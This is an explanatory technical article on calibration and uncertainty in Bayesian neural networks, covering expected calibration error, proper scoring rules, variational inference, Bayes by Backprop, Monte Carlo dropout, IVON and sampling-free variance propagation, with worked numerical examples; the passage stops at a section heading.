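# Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian-process output layers: how they estimate probabilities, how well calibrated they are, and how their uncertainty is reported

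## What does it mean for a classifier's probability to be calibrated?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. A Gaussian-process output layer replaces a network's last layer, and its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. Researchers developed both partly for tasks where the probability of an answer matters as much as the answer. A doctor reading a scan acts differently on "malignant, 0.55" than on "malignant, 0.99", but the probability helps only if it is calibrated. This means, for example, that about 70% of the scans given a 0.7 probability of malignancy turn out to be malignant.

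### From an input to a probability

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a simple non-linear function φ. In the notation of *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), by Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, layer ℓ computes h(ℓ) = φ(w(ℓ) h(ℓ−1)), starting from the raw input, say the pixels of an image. Everything below the last layer is the feature extractor, which turns the input into a vector of learned features. The last layer turns those features into one unbounded score per class, the logit z. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

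pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002 but leaves the classes in the same order. A network can therefore rank the classes correctly and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps to lower a loss on labelled examples. Classifiers usually use the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.02 when that probability is 0.98, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

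### Measuring calibration

When there are many classes, most work considers only the calibration of the top one. The network's confidence is its largest softmax probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, defines a network as calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. A stricter definition applies the same condition to the whole vector of class probabilities. Calibration in this sense is a property of a model on a population of inputs, not of a single prediction, so a model that is calibrated at one hospital may not be at another.

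To check calibration, one sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this fraction, the bin's accuracy, against its average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

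The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights each gap by the size of its bin and adds them up:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total. Take 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are correct, which is 80% and a gap of 0.10. Forty have confidence 0.6, and 26 are correct, which is 65% and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The first group is overconfident and the second underconfident, and the absolute value keeps them from cancelling: across all 100 predictions the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, a difference of only 0.04. The result does depend on how one draws the bins, an awkwardness that matters when methods lie close together.

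### Calibrated and useless

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model assigns every patient a probability of 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because exactly 30% of the patients given that probability are ill, but the model does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this constant prediction as its example of a predictor that is calibrated but inaccurate.

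A second model assigns 0.9 to 250 patients, of whom 225 are ill, and 0.1 to the other 750, of whom 75 are ill. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it is more informative than the constant model. Two standard scores reward both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is the log loss computed on test data. Lower is better for both. The constant model has a Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of 0.61, and the informative one has 0.09 and 0.33. A somewhat overconfident version of the informative model, with 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, has a Brier score of 0.0925. Its ECE is 0.05, worse than the constant model's zero, although it is clearly the more useful model.

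Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, and the forecaster cannot change the second, so the best forecast is q. Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the best forecast for q = 0.7 would be 1, so the score would reward exaggeration. The same split explains the penalty on the constant model. Averaged over groups of patients who received the same forecast, the first term measures miscalibration and the second measures how mixed the groups are. The second term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 when all patients are in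 one group, but it falls to 0.09 when they are sorted into groups that are 90% and 10% ill.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The squared error of a wrong forecast is at most 1, whereas the log score has no upper limit.

### Why ordinary networks are often overconfident

Because the log loss is proper, minimizing it with unlimited data produces calibrated probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee doesn't extend to real training, which lowers the loss on a finite set of examples. A large network can classify nearly all of those examples correctly. After that, larger logits still lower the loss, as in the doubling above, because they move the probability of each correct answer closer to 1 and there are few wrong answers for which the loss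 would rise. The network makes more mistakes on new inputs, and it gives those wrong answers the same inflated confidence.

Guo and colleagues documented the effect in 2017, in a paper that shaped the later debate. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared the older 5-layer LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test data rose.

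Memorising the training set only partly explains overconfidence. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with only an output layer, under ideal conditions where the data follow a logistic model and examples far outnumber weights. They proved that, with normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights, the fitted model is still overconfident at every probability above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. This overconfidence comes from treating the estimated weights as if they were the true ones. The estimated weights always point in a slightly different direction from the true ones, so among inputs to which the fitted model assigns 0.9, the true probability varies and averages below 0.9.

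Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that some of the most recent, notably the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters in a ResNet, and Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major factor. Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) lists a ConvNeXt with 84.0% accuracy and 65.3% average confidence. The same table has a Vision Transformer that was also underconfident, with 81.0% accuracy and 75.5% confidence,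 although Hekler and colleagues count that architecture among the overconfident older generation. So the way a model is trained probably matters at least as much as its architecture.

It is less clear which parts of the training recipe matter. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a model is miscalibrated, some simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss on new data, and that good enough training should already have made that adjustment. Earlier image classifiers fitted every example in their small datasets, so a low training loss was little evidence of a low loss on new data. With massive datasets, the two losses are nearly equal. The argument fits the results of *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, for which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers. Those that started from large pretrained models were consistently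 better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Other results fit less well. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after a simple correction for average confidence the ECE barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). ConvNeXt's underconfidence is also easy to correct, so by this argument good training should have removed it. Hekler and colleagues name heavy data augmentation and regularisation among the possible causes. This is plausible because label smoothing, one common regularisation technique, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, which discourages high confidence by design.

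Overconfidence still grows under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Hekler and colleagues saw confidence rise relative to accuracy in every architecture they tested, which worsened the calibration of the older networks but improved that of the underconfident ones. Chat-style language models are also markedly overconfident. According to Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a language model fresh from pretraining on log loss tends to be calibrated, because if its answers were right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence, shifting some probability away from them would be an easy way to reduce its loss. Later tuning with reinforcement learning has a different objective and breaks the calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*,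 tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after instruction tuning. The ECE of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 0.066 to 0.167, and that of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.062 to 0.421, although both became more accurate.

### Averaging over models

A probability near one half can have two different origins. One is randomness in the outcome, as when two patients have identical scans and records but only one relapses. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more records of the same kind will not remove it. The other is not knowing the right model, which may happen when a skin-lesion classifier meets a type of tumour that appeared only twice in its training data. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more examples would shrink it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the boundary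 between the two depends on the modeller's choices. If someone adds a blood test that explains the relapse, part of what looked like chance turns out to have been missing information. Any numerical split between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on those choices too.

An ordinary network has no place for epistemic uncertainty, because training leaves it with a single setting of the weights. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that says which weight settings w are plausible before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

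p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A setting scores highly if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed labels probable. For a new input x, the predictive distribution averages the class probabilities of every setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Researchers can compute this integral exactly only for the smallest networks. In practice, they draw weight settings from the posterior, or an approximation to it, run the input through each resulting network, and average the softmax outputs.

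A two-class example shows how averaging over credible networks can temper overconfidence. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 4 gives 0.982. Suppose the training data leave the weights uncertain enough that logits of 1 and 7 are equally credible for this input. Those give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.999, which average 0.865. The average logit is still 4, but the curve flattens as it nears 1, so the lower logit reduces the average probability by much more than the higher one raises it. Close to the training data, the credible networks agree and averaging changes little. The correction is largest where the data constrain the weights least, and it addresses the fault that Bai and colleagues isolated, which is treating estimated weights as the true ones.

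Averaging probabilities lowers confidence whether or not it was too high, so it could well make an already underconfident ConvNeXt worse calibrated.

### Two standard rivals

Any Bayesian network has to beat two simpler methods, one of which is the deep ensemble. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. It needs no explicit prior or posterior, but it requires a separate training run for each member. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, but noted earlier reports that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members. Averaging shifts confidence in only one direction, which would explain at least some of that conflict.

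Temperature scaling takes even less computation. It divides all the trained network's logits by one constant T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data, and leaves the network itself unchanged. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. For example, dividing the logits 3, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the overconfident 2017 ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of the underconfident ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%. But T is suited only to data similar to the held-out data. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, EVA was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it under the most severe image corruptions.

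### Two demands on a probability

Calibration does not measure how much credible networks disagree about an input. Suppose two inputs both receive a mean probability of 0.5. For the first, every credible network gives about 0.5, as it would for a coin toss. For the second, half the networks give 0.02 and half give 0.98. A calibration test cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only means and outcomes. Yet a doctor should treat them differently, since further examples or a specialist's opinion might resolve the second but would not help with the first.

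A Bayesian classifier's mean probability should therefore be calibrated, and the spread of probabilities around that mean should reflect how uncertain the training data leave the probability. A classifier can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A temperature-scaled network can be well calibrated, but it gives only one probability for each input, so it has no spread. The members of an ensemble may disagree most where the training data leave the probability most uncertain, but their mean may still be consistently too high or too low.

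The second demand is harder to test. Researchers can check the mean against outcomes, but they normally can't observe the true probability for a single input, so they can't check the spread directly. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, partly get around this by using datasets whose targets are distributions over outcomes. More often, researchers test the spread indirectly, by checking whether it is larger on inputs unlike anything in the training set. The results can differ sharply from those of other uncertainty tests. When Hofman and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers decline the most uncertain cases, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it, however, at recognising images from outside the training distribution.

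## How does variational inference train a network with random weights?

The formula for the posterior over weights is short, but its denominator is out of reach. Bayes' rule divides by p(D), the probability of the training data averaged over every weight setting that the prior allows:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

With one weight, a computer could approximate the integral by evaluating the integrand at 100 values and adding up the results. Two weights would take 10,000 evaluations, and a small digit classifier with 500,000 weights would take 100^500,000. Variational inference avoids the integral by using gradient descent to search a family of simple distributions q(w), usually Gaussians, for the one closest to the posterior.

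### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the posterior, Bayes' rule splits it into parts:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

where E_q is the average over draws from q. The first term on the right is the KL between q and the prior. Rearranging gives

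log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) } + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The last term is never negative, so the part in braces can't exceed log p(D), the log of the evidence. That part is therefore called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log p(D) is the same for every q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires neither p(D) nor the posterior.

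The objective has two terms. The first is minus the log loss on the training set, averaged over weights drawn from q, and is higher for distributions that fit the data better. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior. If q shrinks to a single point, this reduces to ordinary training, with the usual penalty on large weights if the prior is Gaussian and no penalty if it is uniform.

Hinton and van Camp introduced the method for neural networks in 1993 to reduce the number of bits needed to describe the weights. The negative ELBO is the length of a message that transmits the training labels using the network, and a weight specified only roughly takes fewer bits than one given to ten decimal places. According to *Variational Bayes* (2019), few people used the method until 2011 because it was complicated even for the simplest networks. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference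 for Neural Networks*, then gave a version that worked with most architectures. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that variational training was poor at compression, the purpose that had inspired it, and that simple incremental encoding produced much shorter messages. They suggested that this weakness might explain the method's relatively poor performance in practice.

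### Bayes by Backprop

The best-known version is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015). Each weight gets its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of values to learn. The method treats the weights as independent of each other, which is called the mean-field approximation.

The ELBO contains an average over random weights, and gradient descent needs to know how that average changes with μ and σ. Blundell and colleagues separate the randomness from the parameters. They draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set

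w = μ + σε

The weight is still random, but for a given ε it is a simple function of μ and σ, so the chain rule applies. This is reparameterised sampling. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh ε for every weight and compute w.
2. Run the training examples through the resulting network and compute the loss.
3. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the gradient of the loss with respect to w.
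4. The gradient for μ is g, and the gradient for σ is g × ε. Add the gradients of the KL term to both.
5. Move μ and σ a small step downhill.

To keep σ positive, the program stores an unrestricted number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

Suppose a classifier has a single weight w with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, and a positive training example has x = 2. The logit is wx. A draw of ε = −1 gives w = μ + σε = 0.5, a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.731. The gradient of the log loss with respect to w is (0.731 − 1) × 2 = −0.538. A draw of ε = 1 gives w = 1.5, a probability of 0.953 and a gradient of −0.095. Averaged over the two draws, the gradient is −0.316 for μ and 0.222 for σ. A gradient descent step therefore raises μ and lowers σ. It lowers σ because, compared with the loss at the mean weight, the low draw raises the loss more than the high draw reduces it.

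The KL term works against this. For Gaussian weights and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, it has a closed form, which one adds up over the weights:

KL = log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

With s = 1, the KL term is 0.818, and its gradients are 1 for μ and −1.5 for σ. These are larger than the gradients from one training example, so the step moves the weight's distribution back towards the prior. With 100 copies of that training example, the data gradients grow to −31.6 for μ and 22.2 for σ, while the KL gradients stay the same. The step then raises the mean and narrows the spread, which is how a variational posterior becomes more certain as data accumulate.

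The KL applies once to the whole dataset, so it must be divided up when a network trains on mini-batches, which are small random portions of the data. Graves gave each of M mini-batches 1/M of the KL, so that one pass through the data counts it once. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 handwritten digits in batches of 128, which makes 391 mini-batches, so adding the full KL to every batch would weight the prior 391 times too heavily. They preferred an uneven split, with about half the KL in the first batch, a quarter in the second and so on, so that the prior matters most early in the pass.

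Blundell and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian prior with a mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. The KL divergence to this prior has no closed form, so they estimated it from the sampled weights. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.32% with the mixture prior and 2.04% with the plain Gaussian prior, compared with 1.88% for an ordinary network. Learning the prior's widths during training made the results worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then held the network near them. Later implementations use different widths. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives defaults of 0.1 and 1.5, whereas Blundell and colleagues tried narrow components below 0.003.

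Each training step took about twice as long as with dropout, a common training technique that reached an error of 1.36% on the same network. Blundell and colleagues measured classification error on MNIST, not calibration, so the experiment shows that random weights need not reduce accuracy but gives little evidence about whether the probabilities were right. In a separate test on a one-dimensional curve, which was more relevant to uncertainty, the range of predictions widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network's predictions stayed confident.

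When a unit's inputs x are fixed and its weights are independent Gaussians with means μ and variances σ², the weighted sum of the inputs is also Gaussian, with mean Σμx and variance Σσ²x². A program can improve training with little extra computation by drawing that sum directly instead of drawing each weight. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) uses this trick, called local reparameterisation, because it makes the gradients less noisy.

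### Predicting by averaging

At prediction time, q stands in for the posterior, and the program averages the probabilities over weights drawn from it. This is Monte Carlo averaging. Take the one-weight classifier again, with x = 2 and draws of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5:

| Weight | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 0.855 |

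The mean weight alone gives a probability of 0.881. The three evenly spaced draws give probabilities that range from 0.731 to 0.953, with an average of 0.855. Over a very large number of draws, the average is lower still, about 0.845, because a real sample would include some weights further from the mean.

The price is one pass through the network for every draw.

### Dropout as a variational method

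Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Normally all units are switched back on for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on during prediction, runs each input through the network T times with different units switched off, and treats the T outputs as samples from a predictive distribution. It requires no change to training, so it works on any network that already uses dropout.

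Variational inference provides the justification for Monte Carlo dropout. Switching off a unit is the same as setting a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so a dropout network has random weights, with each column either at its learned value or zero. Gal and Ghahramani used distributions of this form as the family q. They showed that the usual dropout loss with a penalty on large weights approximates the negative ELBO of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. In one demonstration, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far past the end of the record. Both ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout predicted absurd values, but ordinary dropout did so with confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a spread wide enough to show that its prediction was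 unreliable.

One gap in the argument is that the user fixes the dropout rate in advance in standard dropout, whereas Bayes by Backprop learns σ, which narrows as examples accumulate. If a weight m is dropped 10% of the time, its contribution to the logit is either mx or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × |mx|, whether the network has seen ten examples or ten million. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved more generally that duplicating every training example any number of times leaves the distribution of a dropout network's predictions exactly the same. They called the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the weight penalty stays in proportion to the average loss. In Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the penalty should weaken as the data grow, but a weaker penalty allows larger weights, which if anything widens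 the spread.

*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) treats the dropout rate as a variational parameter that is adjusted during training. An extra part of the KL term pushes the rate towards 0.5, while the data push it towards zero, more strongly as the number of examples grows. Because ordinary dropout turns each unit either on or off, the network's output does not change smoothly with the rate, as a gradient requires. The method therefore multiplies each unit by a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 as the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, and the epistemic spread shrank.

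Learned dropout rates therefore change in the right direction, though perhaps not by enough. Ten thousand points determine a straight line very precisely, yet the network still dropped at least a fifth of its units. Osband and colleagues noted that learning the rates does not guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it is to exact inference.

Later tests of the spread are mostly unfavourable. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that estimates of disagreement fell in a narrow range, which may be good enough to rank inputs by uncertainty but not to measure how uncertain any one of them is. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) used training data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process became more uncertain inside the gap, as it should. Monte Carlo dropout had nearly the same variance everywhere,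 although its errors in the gap were large, and its results changed with the random seed. These problems were small and synthetic, but it is easiest to see on such problems whether the spread responds to missing data.

### Why large networks seemed out of reach

By the late 2010s, many researchers believed that optimising the ELBO directly could not train a large network well. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list the suspected causes. The number of parameters doubles, and random weights add noise to gradients that are already noisy from mini-batches. Some researchers blamed the priors or the relative weight of the two ELBO terms. Others argued on theoretical grounds that the mean-field family was too restrictive, which is a separate question from how to train it. Together these results suggested that good uncertainty estimates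 required sacrificing accuracy.

Shen and colleagues kept the mean-field Gaussian and changed the optimiser. Bayes by Backprop treats μ and σ as two unrelated lists of numbers and moves both down the gradient. The newer method, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), gets σ from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply on either side of a weight's mean, even small changes do damage, and the weight's distribution should be narrow. Where the loss is flat, it can be wide. The rule is

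σ = 1 / √(N(h + δ))

where N is the number of training examples, h the estimated curvature of the average loss for that weight, and δ the strength of the weight penalty, which serves as the prior. With 1.2 million examples and h + δ = 0.01, σ is 0.009. If h + δ is 100 times larger, σ is 0.0009.

Estimating curvature is normally expensive. An earlier method by Osawa and colleagues had reached ImageNet in 2019, but it had to square the gradient of every example separately, which about doubled the cost. IVON uses the random draw it has already made. If w is the drawn weight, μ its mean and g the gradient at w, the estimate is

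ĥ = g × (w − μ) / σ²

Suppose the loss is aw²/2, whose curvature is a. Its gradient at w = μ + σε is a(μ + σε), so ĥ = a(μ + σε) × ε/σ = aμε/σ + aε². Over many draws, ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, so ĥ averages a. A single estimate can be far off or negative, so IVON keeps a running average, h, and adds a correction that holds it above zero. It then moves the mean by the averaged gradient divided by h + δ. IVON closely resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which also scales each weight's step by a running statistic of its gradients, and the two take nearly the same time per run.

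On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet trained with IVON reached an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022 when Shen and colleagues averaged 64 draws. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, gave 75.2% and 0.066. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the stronger baseline for this kind of network, gave 76.6% and 0.038. Shen and colleagues also trained three language models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 13.0 with AdamW to 12.6 with IVON for the largest model, which has 773 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 for the 355-million model, and from 18.1 to 17.9 for the smallest. These gains are modest, but no variational method had previously trained language models of this size from scratch.

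A comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, includes the older methods. All rows use the same 20-layer ResNet:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
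| Five IVON runs combined | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and worse calibrated than the ordinary network, and this failure gave variational training its poor reputation. Monte Carlo dropout matched IVON on ECE, so its mean probability can be well calibrated even if the spread of its predictions doesn't reliably show where data are missing. Combining five IVON runs gave the best log loss but raised the ECE. One IVON network was already well calibrated, and further averaging probably made the combined predictions underconfident.

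IVON improved the detection of unfamiliar images less than it improved calibration. Shen and colleagues mixed photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, into the CIFAR-10 test images. Given one random image of each kind, networks trained with IVON assigned the higher uncertainty to the house number 89.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for SGD and 88.0% for Monte Carlo dropout.

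Much of IVON's calibration benefit depends on averaging predictions over multiple draws of the weights. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet using only the mean weights had an ECE of 0.152, worse than SGD's 0.113. Averaging over 64 draws cut it to 0.021. Gillis and Trappenberg describe variational inference as adding significant overhead in both training and prediction. IVON removes most of the training overhead, but 64 passes per input still require a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues also report that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a layer found in many image networks that rescales its inputs using statistics of the current mini-batch.

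### Matching slopes instead of maximising the ELBO

The ELBO averages over draws from q, so it heavily penalises a q that puts weight where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises one that misses a whole region where the posterior is high. When the posterior has several separate peaks, q therefore tends to cover only one.

*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the ELBO with a comparison of scores. A score here is the gradient of a distribution's log density with respect to the weights. The unknown p(D) only adds a constant to the log posterior, so it vanishes from the gradient. For one Gaussian weight, the score is −(w − μ)/σ², which is a straight line in w. Fitting it means choosing μ and σ so that the line's values match the slopes of the log posterior at the sampled weights.

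Kim's algorithm draws weights from the current q, computes the posterior's score at those weights from a mini-batch, and fits a new q by reducing the squared difference between its score and the posterior's. A second term keeps the new q close to the current one and grows stronger during training. Because the draws come from the current q, the algorithm treats them as fixed and doesn't have to differentiate through the sampling, which saves memory. For a Vision Transformer with 305 million weights, a step took 0.43 seconds and used 2.3 gigabytes of memory. Reparameterised ELBO training took 0.30 seconds and used 6.85 gigabytes, and ordinary training took 0.20 seconds and used 2.09 gigabytes.

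Kim started from pretrained weights and trained this transformer and a 101-layer ResNet on four small image collections. On photographs of pets, the ResNet's error was 9.1% with either objective, but its ECE fell from 0.080 with the ELBO to 0.044 with score matching. The transformer's ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.036. This ECE counts the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, so it can't be compared with IVON's. Score matching had the lowest ECE in all eight comparisons, though Monte Carlo dropout had a better log loss in two.

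It is unclear why score matching helped. It was meant to capture several peaks, but in these experiments q was still a single Gaussian with independent weights, which has only one peak. More stable optimisation or a better choice of σ could explain the gain. Kim compared score matching with the older way of maximising the ELBO but not with IVON, so the results don't show whether the objective or the optimiser matters more.

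### Predicting without sampling

Another line of work tries to get the benefit of averaging from a single pass. In the one-weight classifier, the weight has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and the input is 2. The logit therefore has mean 2 and variance 0.25 × 2² = 1, which one can work out without drawing any weights. Averaging the probability over that distribution of logits gives 0.845, the same answer as a very large number of draws. Variance propagation applies this idea layer by layer. Each unit carries a mean and a variance, and every layer has a rule for turning the incoming pair into an outgoing one. If a weight has mean μ and variance σ², and the incoming value has mean m and variance v, their product has mean μm and variance

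σ²m² + μ²v + σ²v

assuming that the two are independent. A unit that adds up many such products adds their means and variances.

Non-linear layers are harder. Streamlining, a method from 2025, approximates each one as linear. The means then match those of a network with every weight set to its mean, all the way to the output layer, and the random weights affect only the variances. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) instead compute the exact mean and variance of each activation function's output, and they derive a better rule for normalisation layers. Their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), still makes the crude assumptions that units are independent and that a transformer's attention weights are fixed. The errors accumulate with depth, so CVP also fits a few scaling factors for the variances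 on held-out data, much as temperature scaling does for the logits.

A CVP prediction costs 2.2 to 2.9 times as much as one draw. Wieczorek and colleagues tested it on networks trained with IVON, including the ImageNet ResNets of Shen and colleagues:

| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Relative time | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| Mean weights, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.013 |
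| Two draws | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.012 |
| Four draws | 4.0 | 0.89 | 0.016 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 |

CVP has the best log loss, but temperature scaling achieves about the same ECE in a third of the time. ECE is a poor guide here because using two draws gives the lowest ECE but the worst log loss. The 64 draws used by Shen and colleagues had a higher ECE (0.022) but a lower log loss (0.87).

CVP is more useful for deciding which questions a model should decline to answer. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the largest share of inputs a model could answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%. For ViLT, a model that answers questions about pictures, the share was 2.4% with the mean weights, 2.5% after temperature scaling, 10.5% with four draws and 10.8% with CVP. For BEiT-3, a larger model that judged whether statements about pairs of photographs were true, the share rose from 8.5% to 14.6%. Those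 results varied so much between training runs that part of the difference could be chance. Temperature scaling can't help much here because it adjusts every input's logits by the same factor, whereas CVP lowers confidence most on the inputs where the random weights have the most effect.

Storing a variance with every mean roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only posteriors from IVON, and only models that classify or choose an answer. They left generating text and recognizing inputs unlike the training data for later work.

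## What does the exact posterior over weights predict, and can it be sampled?

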